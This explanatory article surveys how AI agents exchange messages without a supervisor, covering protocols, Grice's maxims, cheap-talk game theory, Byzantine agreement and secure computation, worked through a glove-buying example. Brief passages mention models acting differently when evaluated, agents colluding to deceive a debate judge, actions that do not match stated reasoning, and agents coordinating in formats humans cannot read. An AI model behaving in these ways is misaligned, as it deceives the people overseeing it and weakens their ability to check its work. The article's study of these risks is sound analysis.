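# How AI Agents Communicate Without a Supervisor, and How Reliable Their Protocols Are Against Adversaries

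## Agents, messages and the work a supervisor does

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a task over several steps and can send and receive messages. It plans, acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor, checks the results, and plans again. People disagree about what separates an agent from a chatbot. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents.

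When agents exchange messages, they usually have a supervisor, a third party with authority to check messages, decide the outcome or enforce it. This may be a person who reads the result or a program that hands out the work. Some exchanges have no supervisor. For example, a customer's shopping agent may write to a shop's sales agent when no single organisation controls both. Whether such an exchange ends well depends partly on whether each side contributes what the shared purpose requires, a norm that the philosopher Paul Grice called the cooperative principle. It also depends on what happens when one side gains by misleading the other.

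Agent-to-agent work is growing quickly, but from what seems to be a low level. *Multi-Agent Systems and Orchestration* (Trent, 2026) cites a figure from the data company Databricks that multi-agent workflows rose 327% in four months across more than 20,000 of its customers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), based on consultations with companies for the Australian government, reports that few of them connected different agents on purpose. The main exception was coding assistants, which start worker agents for parts of a job and so act as their supervisor. The consultations also found customers' own agents visiting services that companies had built for people, where nobody oversees both sides.

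### Messages and protocols

A message is any text or data that one agent sends to another. Its format is the set of fields it must contain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a minimal format with a sender, a receiver, content, a pointer to the message it answers, and a type such as "inform", "request", "propose" or "accept". *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes a fuller format in which every task also has a state (working, completed, failed), so that a program can detect a failure and retry, unless an agent has wrongly marked the task as completed.

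A fixed format still prevents many ordinary errors. Reid and colleagues give the example of an office chatbot that asks a booking agent in plain prose for a trip to Sydney. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the request had been a form with an empty field for the departure airport, the booking agent would have stopped and asked.

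*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) defines a protocol as a set of rules for the format, sequence and meaning of messages. Agents that have to reach a decision also need rules for when the exchange ends and how to tell what was decided. The term's meaning varies between papers. In *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, "protocol" means only the message format, while a separate component, "routing", handles whether to send a message and to whom.

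The message format ensures that the receiver can recognise an "accept" message, but only the rules of the exchange determine whether an acceptance binds the sender, how many acceptances make a deal, and whether a later message can withdraw one. Designers can define "accept" in terms of the sender's beliefs and intentions, which nobody else can inspect, or in terms of a public record of commitments. Many modern approaches favour the public record, according to *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026), which compares two message standards. An outsider can then confirm that a commitment exists without having to infer what the agent believed or intended.

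### Four jobs, and what happens without them

Suppose four clinics want to buy gloves together, and each sends an agent to choose the supplier. Each clinic needs 250 boxes. Two suppliers, Alder and Birch, normally charge €10 a box, but for a joint order of 1,000 boxes Alder charges €8 and Birch €9. The purchase is routine if all four clinics trust one purchasing officer to handle it. The officer does four separate jobs, and the group can lose any one of them without losing the others.

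**Assigning work.** The officer would tell one agent to collect prices, another delivery times, another safety inspections and another contract terms. Without the officer, three agents may ask for prices while none reads the inspections, and the group then makes a bad choice even though all four agents are honest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this miscoordination, a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) stresses that delegation involves handing over authority and responsibility as well as splitting up the task, so that someone is accountable if the inspections go unread.

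**Checking claims.** Suppose one agent reports that Alder's gloves failed a leak test. An officer would open the test report. Without an officer, the other three agents may have only a message that takes no effort to send, binds nobody and can't be verified, which game theorists call cheap talk. If they do have access to the report, each can look it up, but that triples the total effort, and in practice they may not bother. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language-model agent typically takes a peer's faulty output as a premise and builds on it, so that a small error grows as it passes between agents. Software can do some of the checking. *MASBench* includes automatic guards that reject messages with invented quantities or unsupported coordinates. That works where the system holds evidence to compare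 a message with, but no such evidence exists for a claim like "the salesman promised delivery by Friday".

**Deciding disputes.** Two agents favour Alder for its price and two favour Birch for its faster delivery. The officer would pick one. Sander and colleagues list the usual ways for a group of agents to agree on one answer: majority voting, a search for consensus, or a judge agent that makes the final decision. A judge agent is a supervisor, while voting needs none, but four voters can split two against two, and without a tie-break rule they keep talking until time runs out.

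**Enforcing commitments.** The group settles on Alder, at €2,000 per clinic. Another seller then offers one clinic its 250 boxes at €7 each, which would save that clinic €250. If it leaves, the other three no longer reach 1,000 boxes and must pay €10 a box, or €500 more each. An officer with signed orders could hold the clinic to the deal. Among the agents alone, a promise is credible only if breaking it has later consequences for the agent that breaks it. Reid and colleagues note that agents' identities are transient and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them. Supervisors can also enforce limits on the discussion itself. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) has them impose budgets and stopping rules, without which a discussion can keep running and costing money.

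A protocol without a supervisor has to do each of these jobs another way or go without it. Game theory's idealised version of the officer is the mediator, who collects everyone's private information and tells each participant what to do.

### An orchestrator, a judge, or nobody

Real systems spread the four jobs in different ways.

| Job | Orchestrator and workers | Debate before a judge | Peers |
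|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning work | The orchestrator | The rules, which fix the roles | The agents, among themselves |
| Checking claims | The orchestrator, where it can | The opposing debater, then the judge | Each agent for itself |
| Deciding disputes | The orchestrator | The judge | A vote, or gradual agreement |
| Enforcing commitments | The orchestrator, which can stop a worker | The reward for winning | Nobody, unless the agents can punish or exclude |

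An orchestrator is an agent that breaks a job into parts, hands them to workers and assembles the results. This arrangement is convenient but fragile, because the workers generally cannot see the whole task and so cannot catch the orchestrator's mistakes. Peers are agents with equal standing. They may share one goal, or each may have its own ongoing task, like a finance agent and a personnel agent in the same company. Peers with separate tasks can compete for the same resources even though nobody told them to.

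The word "debate" causes trouble here, because researchers use it for two protocols that have little in common.

In judged debate, AI systems argue before a judge, who decides. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the basic form. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then reads the whole exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), so each agent has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method is designed for judges who may know much less than the debaters. It is a form of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check.

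Peer debate has no judge. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a language model answer the same question separately. Each copy then read the others' answers and revised its own, and this step was repeated. Most of their tests used three agents and two rounds. The copies almost always converged on one answer. If a group does not converge, a majority vote can choose the answer, and many versions of the protocol end with one.

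*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes judged debate from peer debate. The distinction is worth keeping because a result about one is weak evidence about the other. A judged debater wins by finding fault, so it has a reason to attack an opponent's confident mistake. Peer debaters are instructed to update their answers in light of the others, and Du and colleagues observed that their models were rather agreeable, so the group is inclined to go along with such a mistake.

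### Who takes part

How much supervision a group can do without depends on who is in it. Four kinds of participant recur in the research.

An honest but fallible agent follows the protocol and passes on the information it has, including any errors. Much of what goes wrong among today's agents can happen without any agent behaving worse than this.

A self-interested agent follows the protocol when doing so serves its interests. These interests usually belong to its principal, the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. The clinic that left for a €7 offer needed only an agent that served it well. Tomašev and colleagues say that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda of their own, though they point to laboratory cases of models that behaved differently when being evaluated. They expect this to change once agents act for many different clients whose aims the other side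 does not know. Self-interest is at least predictable, and a designer can work with it by changing the incentives.

A Byzantine agent may depart from the protocol in any way, including by lying. The name comes from a 1982 paper about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. A designer who assumes Byzantine agents makes no guess about their motives, so the protocol can't rely on incentives and has to work whatever those agents do. Experiments often restrict these agents more. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), Byzantine agents can propose any value with any justification, but they can't forge an identity, block a message or tell different peers different things.

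Colluding agents coordinate against the interests of those the protocol is meant to serve. Two of the clinics' agents might steer the group to Birch because Birch has promised their clinics a private rebate. Collusion is a problem for any scheme that relies on agents to check each other. The standard form of judged debate assumes that the debaters really are opponents, but *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced agents might collaborate to deceive the judge.

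These four can look alike to the agents in the exchange. A false report that Alder failed a leak test could have the same wording whether it came from a misread document, a clinic that prefers Birch, a hijacked agent or a pair of agents with a side deal.

### What counts as success

Accuracy is the share of outcomes that match a known correct answer. It suits tasks like arithmetic or writing code that can be tested, but works much less well for choosing a supplier.

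Groups that must agree on something need two further measures. Validity means that the agreed result is permitted, and liveness means that the group reaches a result. In the game that Berdoz and colleagues ran, each honest agent starts with a number between 0 and 50, and the group has to settle on one. A result is valid only if all the honest agents end up with the same number and one of them had proposed it at the start. The game ends when two thirds of all the agents vote to stop, and liveness fails if that has not happened after 50 rounds. Groups stalled far more often than they settled on a bad number. Rules that protect validity can also make it harder to reach a result. If the clinics required unanimity, no three of them could force a bad supplier on the fourth, but any one agent could block the purchase for good.

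Collective payoff is the total that all participants gain or lose, and it matters most when they are self-interested. The four clinics together pay €8,000 if they all keep to the deal with Alder, and €9,250 if one leaves. The clinic that leaves is better off, so anyone who measured only its agent's result would count this as a success.

An interpretable outcome is a result that an outside person can read, together with the reasons and commitments that led to it. A clinic manager should be able to open the record and find which supplier the agents chose, at what price, who promised how many boxes, and why they ruled out the alternative. This record is drawn from the messages between agents and the trace, which is the log of what each agent received, reasoned, did and observed. Even a complete trace may be hard to interpret, because it can be far too long to read and an agent's actions may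 not match its stated reasoning, which Reid and colleagues list among common failures. They also see a conflict between interpretability and performance, because agents may coordinate more efficiently in compressed formats that people cannot read. A group of agents could therefore score well on accuracy, validity, liveness and payoff while leaving the manager unable to tell how they chose the supplier.

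## When theory says a message can be believed

A readable record is of little use if its messages were misleading, and the agents have to decide what to believe long before a manager reads it. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, observed that talk is usually a joint effort. Listeners assume that a speaker is following the cooperative principle and interpret the words accordingly. Grice sorted the principle's demands into four groups of maxims, and an agent in the clinics' glove purchase could break any of them.

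| Maxims | What they ask | A message that breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more | "Birch charges €9 a box", with no mention that the price needs a joint order of 1,000 boxes |
| Quality | Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack evidence for | "Alder's gloves failed a leak test", from an agent that has seen no test report |
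| Relation | Be relevant | A history of Alder's ownership, in reply to the question whether a clinic will commit to 250 boxes |
| Manner | Be clear, unambiguous, brief and orderly | "We'll take the usual amount by the end of the week", to an agent with no record of past orders |

The message about Birch's price is true, but it could still cost a clinic money. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) use a similar case against AI researchers who equate honesty with the maxim of Quality. St Athanasius was rowing on a river when his persecutors rowed up and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He answered "Not far away" and rowed on. He said only what he believed, but less than the question called for. They conclude that honesty in speech means following the whole cooperative principle, and they add a fifth maxim, Consideration, under which a speaker should not assert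 something if they have reason to think that the listener, given the listener's stakes, would not rely on evidence like the speaker's. A forecast good enough for deciding whether to carry an umbrella may be too weak for someone planning a dangerous hike.

Grice's maxims depend on a purpose that both sides accept. His model case is two people mending a car together, who share that immediate aim even if each wants to drive off and leave the other stranded. He suggested that people mostly comply because they learned the habit as children and because telling the truth takes less effort than inventing lies. Language models may partly pick up the habit from human text, but telling the truth saves them no effort, because a false sentence takes as much computation to generate as a true one. Grice also hoped to show that compliance is rational for anyone who cares about the aims of conversation, but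 he was unsure whether he could. He noted that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim may mislead. His aim was to explain how people convey more than they literally say, which did not require a way to detect or punish such violations, and he proposed none.

The purpose can also be unclear. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues point out that the demands of honesty depend on the speaker's social role, and that nobody has settled the social roles of AI systems. A shop's sales agent might have to be as candid with a customer's agent as an adviser would be, or only as candid as a salesman, and the two agents may well make different assumptions about which applies.

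### Sincerity as part of a message's meaning

In the 1990s, designers of software agents tried to build cooperative norms into the messages themselves. Two prominent results were KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and the agent communication language of FIPA (Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents). According to Monz's *Modeling Ambiguity in a Multi-Agent System*, both used some of Grice's principles to define what a message means.

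Monz builds a small system of the same kind, with one message type, "tell". An agent may tell a group a sentence only under three conditions. First, the agent must know that the sentence is true, which covers Quality. Second, it must know that the content is not yet common knowledge in the group, which covers Quantity. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Third, if the sentence has other readings, the group must already know whether each of those is true or false, so that no receiver can pick the wrong one, which covers part of Manner. When these conditions hold, sending the message makes its content common knowledge in the group.

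Monz guarantees the result by assuming that agents tell only what they know and that hearers never doubt them. Under the definition, a sender that lies has not performed a proper "tell", but the receiver gets the same text either way. Checking whether the sender followed the rules would require inspecting its beliefs. The owner of an older program that stored its beliefs in a database could do that, but an agent from another company could not. A language model has no such database, and its own account of its beliefs is a message that would also need checking.

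The usual reply is to define messages by public commitments instead. Once a clinic's agent sends "accept" to a proposal to buy from Alder, the clinic is committed to the group to order 250 boxes by Friday if the other three clinics order too. On Friday, anyone with the log and the order book can check whether the clinic kept the commitment, broke it, or never had to act on it because another clinic dropped out.

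This works well for promises. It can also work for factual claims if a claim commits the sender to something checkable, such as producing the leak-test report on request. But some claims have no supporting report, and recording a broken commitment does not by itself penalize the sender. In either case, the receiver can still consider what the sender stood to gain.

### A sender with a small reason to exaggerate

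Game theorists assume nearly the opposite of what Grice did. In their models, the sender tells the truth only when it benefits from doing so, and the receiver knows this. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that talk can still be useful between two such parties, even though it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. People act on what they hear, and a listener with wrong information may do something that is bad for the speaker as well.

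Their first example is a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. The employer has a demanding job and an easy one, and wants to give Sally the one that suits her ability. If she would be stressed in a job too hard for her and bored in one too easy, she says how able she is, and the employer can believe her. In a second version, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, so she would always say "my ability is high" and the employer learns nothing from it. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives the general rule that cheap talk can convey information only if senders with different information want the receiver to do different things.

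Most real cases lie between these two, with interests that overlap but don't match. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what information can be communicated in such cases. Suppose the clinics share a reserve of 1,500 boxes of gloves, and a storekeeper agent decides how many to release when a clinic asks. The clinic's agent knows the true need, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1,500. The storekeeper wants to release exactly that amount, but the clinic wants 75 boxes more as a cushion. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the amount released and its preferred amount, so large errors are much worse than small ones.

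An exact figure is not believable here. If the storekeeper took reports at face value, a clinic that needed 600 boxes would ask for 675. If the storekeeper subtracted 75 from every request, the clinic would ask for 750, and it would answer any larger discount with a larger exaggeration. Farrell and Rabin argue that a message can be meaningful without having a precise meaning. Rough categories can still be believable because, when there are only a few, the only possible exaggeration may be too big to be worth making.

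With a cushion of 75 boxes, the clinic can credibly use at most three categories.

| Report | True need | Boxes the storekeeper releases |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 200 | 100 |
| Medium | 200 to 700 | 450 |
| High | 700 to 1,500 | 1,100 |

The storekeeper knows only the range the clinic reports, so the best response is to release the midpoint of that range. A clinic that needs exactly 200 boxes would like 275. Releases of 100 and 450 both miss that by 175, so the clinic is indifferent between reporting "low" and "medium". A clinic that needs less than 200 does better with "low", and one that needs slightly more does better with "medium". The same holds at 700 boxes, where the clinic would like 775 and both available releases miss by 325. The clinic gains nothing by lying, and the storekeeper gains nothing by second-guessing the reports. Game theorists call this an equilibrium because neither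 side can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

The cut points have to be in the right places. Suppose a designer gave the agents a form with three equal ranges of 500 boxes, so that the releases were 250, 750 and 1,250. A clinic that needed 450 would like 525, which is closer to 750 than to 250, so it would report "medium" instead of "low". The storekeeper would soon have reason to stop taking the form literally.

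To find the cut points in general, put the reserve on a scale from 0 to 1 and write *b* for the sender's bias, here 75/1,500 or 1/20. Let the cut points be a₀ = 0, a₁, a₂ and so on up to 1. A sender exactly at the cut point aᵢ would like aᵢ + *b*, and must find the midpoints of the two neighbouring ranges equally far from that. As Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, shows, this condition simplifies to

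aᵢ₊₁ = 2aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁ + 4*b*

which means that each range is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. In the example the ranges are 200, 500 and 800 boxes long, with steps of 300, or four times 75. The pull is always upward, so the higher categories have to become vaguer to stay credible. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, gives the solution as aᵢ = a₁*i* + 2*i*(*i* − 1)*b*. The last cut point must equal 1 and the first range must have some length, so *N* ranges fit only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. With *b* = 1/20, three ranges give 0.6, which fits, and four give 1.2, which does not. Setting 3a₁ + 0.6 = 1 puts the first cut point at 2/15, and the formula then puts the second at 7/15. Those are the 200 and 700 boxes in the table. A smaller cushion of 15 boxes would allow seven ranges.

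When the bias is 1/4 (375 boxes) or more, a clinic's report conveys no information. If the scale is split into two ranges at some cut point, the two releases are always 750 boxes apart, and their midpoint is half the cut point plus 375. With a bias of 375, a clinic whose need is exactly at the cut point wants the cut point plus 375. That is closer to the larger release, so clinics just below the cut point also report "high". Lowering the cut point doesn't help until it reaches zero, which leaves only one category.

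The lost detail hurts the clinic as well. With three categories, the storekeeper typically misses the true need by about 190 boxes (the root-mean-square error), compared with 433 if it ignored the reports and always released 750. If the clinic could commit to exact reports, it would always get 75 boxes fewer than it wants, and its average loss would be about a seventh of its loss with three categories. The clinic cannot make that commitment credible just by promising, because the storekeeper knows the clinic would exaggerate once believed.

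Sobel and Crawford proved that equilibrium messages are always ranges of this kind, under fairly general assumptions about the two sides' preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to the paper, found errors in the original proof and supplied a correct one, so the theorem stands. Every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender sends noise and the receiver ignores it, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd between parties who share a language and have no reason to lie. They argue that people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That is a claim about how people behave, and the mathematics alone does not rule babbling out.

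### What else a biased sender can say credibly

Some changes to the set-up of a single number on a single scale let the sender credibly convey more information. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who cannot credibly call either one excellent, but can credibly say which is better because the seller gains equally from selling either. If each good's value to the buyer, and the value of buying nothing, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, this comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also makes the buyer better off.

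A receiver may also be unsure whether the sender is biased. Jiang describes a 2003 study by Morgan and Stocken of stock analysts, some of whom share the investor's interests while others want to push the price up. The investor can fully believe only bad news, because a biased analyst has no reason to invent it. By the same logic, a storekeeper that suspects some clinics of padding their orders can still trust a very small order.

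Evidence makes the biggest difference to whether a message can be believed. Suppose suppliers can stay silent about their inspection scores but cannot forge them. The supplier with the best score publishes it. Buyers then know that any silent supplier has at most the second-best score, so the supplier with that score publishes too, and the same reasoning applies to each supplier down the list. Sobel notes that this depends on everyone agreeing which scores are better. When they do agree, a rule that makes certificates hard to forge gets self-interested suppliers to disclose more than any instruction to be candid would.

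### Promises that keep themselves

Agents also send messages about what they plan to do. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to such a message. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry out the plan once the listener believes the message.

In one coordination game, Susan and Roberto want to eat together, and their town has three equally good restaurants. Each gets a payoff of 3 if they meet at one of them and nothing if they go to different ones. When Susan says "I'm off to Eatery 2", her statement passes both tests. She wants Roberto to go there only if she is going herself, and if she expects him to go, she will go too. Her message is therefore enough for them to coordinate.

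In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is not credible. Suppose Susan and Roberto now work on a joint project, and each chooses high or low effort. They get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5, so each does better by slacking whatever the other does. Susan's message "I will put in high effort" is not self-signaling, because she wants Roberto to work hard whatever she plans to do. It is also not self-committing, because she does better by slacking even if he believes her.

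A promise can stop being self-committing when prices change. While Alder's €8 is the cheapest offer, "we will order our 250 boxes from Alder" is self-committing, because any clinic that drops out has to pay €10. Once a rival offers one clinic a price of €7, that clinic gains by breaking its promise. The message is the same in both cases, so an agent that judges promises by their wording will miss the difference.

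Some statements pass only one of the two tests. Suppose two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0 while the other gets 8. "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best to hunt stag too. It is not self-signaling, because even a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits gets 8 instead of 7 if the other hunts stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the other hunter should ignore the statement. Farrell and Rabin take his argument seriously but suspect that talking would still help a good deal.

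When both sides talk, credible statements can conflict. If two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events, each can announce a favourite, and each announcement passes both tests, but they still have no plan. The clinics' agents would be in a similar position, with two announcing for Alder and two for Birch. Farrell and Rabin report an experiment with a roughly comparable game in which one-way messages coordinated players much better than two-way messages, though many players announced plans that failed both tests. In such cases, a protocol that sets who speaks first may help more than a longer discussion.

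Farrell and Rabin observe that people seem to lie less, and to doubt each other less, than game theory suggests they should. They also note that in experiments with moderate stakes, many people treat the prisoner's dilemma as if it were a coordination game and are willing to cooperate if the other player does. The theory applies to agents that follow their incentives exactly, and experiments are needed to show whether agents built on language models do.

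### When honesty pays in the long run

The prisoner's dilemma changes if the same two players expect to meet again. Suppose that after each round of the effort game, another follows with probability *p*. Both players use a trigger strategy, which means they work hard until the other slacks, then slack for good. A player who slacks gains 1 now, getting 8 instead of 7, and loses 1 in every later round, getting 6 instead of 7. The expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*), which reaches 1 when *p* is 1/2. So if another round is at least as likely as not, a player expects to do at least as well by keeping the promise as by breaking it.

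The future has to be open-ended as well as long. If both players know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by slacking in it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An agent that exists for one task with a fixed number of steps is always close to its last round.

Each player must also be able to see what the other did. If players detect only one breach in four, the same calculation requires a probability of 4/5 that the game continues. Promises are usually easier to check than claims. The order book shows whether a clinic ordered its 250 boxes, but the storekeeper may never find out whether a clinic that reported "high" really needed 700. Under a strict trigger strategy, a single misread message can also end cooperation for good, even when both agents meant well. More forgiving rules avoid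 this, but they reduce the penalty for an occasional deliberate breach.

Finally, the players must recognise each other. If an agent can cheat and return under a new name, the agent it cheated cannot punish it. Reputation extends the argument to agents that rarely meet the same partner twice, because an agent that cheats one partner loses business with others who hear of it. This requires that identities last and that true reports reach future partners, but a report of cheating may itself be cheap talk from a competitor. Reid and colleagues noted that agents' identities are often transient, so recognition is the condition that present systems are least likely to meet without deliberate design.

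Even when all these conditions hold, the players may not cooperate, because always slacking is also an equilibrium. An offer to cooperate also does not prove good faith. In the effort game, a player who plans to cheat at once would make the offer too, because getting 8 in the first round and 6 afterwards beats getting 6 in every round without cooperation. Farrell and Rabin note that such an offer becomes self-signaling if the punishment leaves the cheater worse off than if the two had never started cooperating.

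Their example of a trigger strategy is two competing firms that agree to cut output and share a monopoly's profits. Each firm keeps its word because the other would retaliate if it didn't, and their customers pay higher prices. Lasting identities, visible actions and a long future together give partners a reason to be honest with each other, but they support collusion against outsiders in the same way.

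## Proofs about replacing a trusted third party with messages

The prospect of future business discourages an agent that cares about its payoff from lying, but a Byzantine agent may lie regardless of the consequences. Since around 1980, computer scientists have worked out how many honest participants a group needs to reach a decision despite Byzantine members. Game theorists have asked more broadly when a group can achieve through messages alone everything that a trusted mediator could achieve for it. Both fields offer proofs, so their conclusions are certain wherever their assumptions hold.

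### One liar among three

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) imagined a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants by messenger. The commander and any of the lieutenants may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The messages are unsigned, so a traitor can send anything, including a false report of what someone else wrote.

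Suppose three clinics try this. Clinic A announces the supplier, and B and C check with each other. B receives "Alder" from A, but C tells B that A said "Birch". Either C is lying about what A said, or A sent different names to B and C. B receives the same messages in both cases.

If C is the liar, B must order from Alder, because A is honest. B cannot tell this case from the one where A is the liar, so it must order from Alder then too. By the same reasoning C, which A told "Birch", must order from Birch. So when A is the liar, the two honest clinics buy from different suppliers. More rounds of questions do not help, because the liar can keep its story consistent. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this one have often "proved" false results in this field, and they refer to a rigorous proof in their 1980 paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*.

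Adding a fourth clinic solves the problem. A sends a name to B, C and D, and each relays the name it received to the other two. Each then follows the majority of the three names it holds. If D is the liar, B and C each hold A's true choice twice and at most one false name. If A is the liar, B, C and D all relay honestly, so they hold the same three names and reach the same result. The exchange takes nine messages.

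In general, a group with *f* traitors needs at least 3*f* + 1 participants. This follows from the three-clinic case. Suppose six programs could withstand two traitors. Three clinics could then run two programs each, and one lying clinic would control only two of the six, so the three clinics would withstand one liar, which is impossible. The same limit applies even if the generals only need to agree roughly, for example by attacking within ten minutes of each other.

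The protection requires a lot of communication. Any solution needs up to *f* + 1 rounds of messages, and in the original protocol the last round alone can involve 3,024 separate messages when three of the ten participants are traitors, although a designer can combine many of them.

With signatures that nobody can forge, a group can pass on one participant's order correctly however many traitors it contains. If A signs "Alder" for B and "Birch" for C, the two clinics can compare messages, prove that A sent both, and fall back on a default agreed in advance. C can no longer invent a message from A either. If the members vote on their own separate values, the honest ones still need to outnumber the traitors, and Lamport's later note on the 1980 paper gives 2*f* + 1 members as enough for *f* traitors.

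If A announces that Alder's gloves failed a leak test, the protocol ensures only that every honest clinic works from the same announcement, not that the announcement is true. For important inputs, Lamport and colleagues recommend using several separate sources.

### Slow agents and dead agents

These protocols assume that a participant can notice when a message is missing, which requires clocks that roughly agree and a limit on how long messages take. Asynchronous systems have no such limit, and the guarantees possible in them are much weaker.

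*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous system if even one participant may stop without warning. Participants in the model never lie, and the network delivers every message exactly once, though possibly after a long delay. A decision cannot be guaranteed because the other participants cannot tell whether one has stopped or is just slow.

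The proof has two steps. First, any such protocol has a starting position from which either decision is still possible, depending on the order in which messages arrive. Second, from any position where both decisions are still possible, the network can deliver the next due message, perhaps after some others, and leave both possible. An unlucky order of deliveries can therefore postpone the decision forever, even if every message arrives.

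This is purely a failure of liveness, since the group never settles on two different results. Fischer and colleagues say the problem may still be solvable in practice under realistic timing assumptions or a weaker requirement, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. Halpern (2008) notes in *Computer Science and Game Theory* that protocols in which participants make random choices can reach agreement with a probability as high as the designer likes.

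A sensible time limit is hard to choose for language-model agents. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed three models on competition mathematics. The fastest took 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest 370.6, so a one-minute limit would have shut out honest agents that were still working. On easier problems, which model was slowest also changed from round to round.

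### Computing with numbers nobody reveals

A mediator makes agreement trivial, because everyone can send it a value and it can return the majority. It can also work with private information. Suppose the clinics want to know how many gloves they need in total, but no clinic wants the others to see its own figure. A purchasing officer could collect the four numbers and announce the sum. Secure multiparty computation is a set of methods that let participants compute such a result themselves, without anyone learning more about the others' inputs than the result reveals.

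One of the main tools is secret sharing. A clinic that needs 250 boxes picks a random straight line that has the value 250 at position 0, say 250 + 30*x*. It sends one point on the line to each of the four agents, which receive 280, 310, 340 and 370. One point does not determine a line, so an agent alone cannot work out the figure, but any two honest agents could recover it by combining their points. Real protocols use a finite set of numbers so that a single point reveals nothing about the figure.

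Now suppose the third agent falsely reports 350. The other three points still lie on one line, so the group can identify the false one and read off 250. With only three agents, any two points would fit some line and the group could not tell which point was false, so tolerating one liar again takes at least four participants.

To find the total need, each clinic shares its figure in this way. Each agent then adds up the points it holds. These sums lie on a line whose value at 0 is the total, so the group can find it without reconstructing any clinic's figure. Multiplication takes more steps, but addition and multiplication together are enough for any calculation a mediator could do on a finite set of inputs.

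Researchers worked out the main limits in the 1980s. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson showed that more than 3*t* participants can compute any such function securely when up to *t* are malicious, without assuming that any code is hard to break. Geffner and Halpern (2021), in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, count an output as correct if it follows from the honest agents' real inputs and whatever inputs the malicious agents chose to submit. So a clinic that overstates its need can still distort the total, as it could with a mediator.

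The method also makes the record harder to interpret. A clinic manager who opens the log sees the total and many random-looking points, because the protocol is designed to hide the individual figures.

### How many players can do without a mediator

Secure computation assumes that some participants are malicious and the rest are honest. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern added self-interested participants in 2006. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2018) gives the full set of results, including proofs that the thresholds cannot in general be lower.

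The proofs allow for two kinds of deviation among *n* players. Up to *k* players, whose aims the others know, may form a coalition and depart from the protocol if they gain by it. Up to *t* more may do anything. These *t* players need not be malicious; their aims may simply be unknown. Halpern's example is file-sharing networks, where some users share a great many files even though they gain nothing by it and may risk a lawsuit.

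A plan is (*k*, *t*)-robust if no group of *t* players can make the others worse off, and no coalition of *k* players can make all its members better off, even with the *t* players' help and all their private information pooled. For a plan that is robust when a mediator runs it, the theorems establish when cheap talk among the players can replace the mediator, producing the same actions with the same probabilities and remaining robust.

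| Number of players | What they need besides private channels | How well talk replaces the mediator | Smallest group for *k* = 1, *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3*k* + 3*t* | Nothing | Exactly, within a fixed number of rounds | 7 |
| More than 2*k* + 3*t* | Known payoffs and a punishment strategy | Exactly, with no fixed limit on rounds | 6 |
| More than 2*k* + 2*t* | A broadcast channel | As closely as the designer likes | 5 |
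| More than *k* + 3*t* | Cryptography | As closely as the designer likes | 5 |
| More than *k* + *t* | Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | As closely as the designer likes | 3 |

"As closely as the designer likes" means that a player who deviates might gain something, but the designer can make that gain as small as they want.

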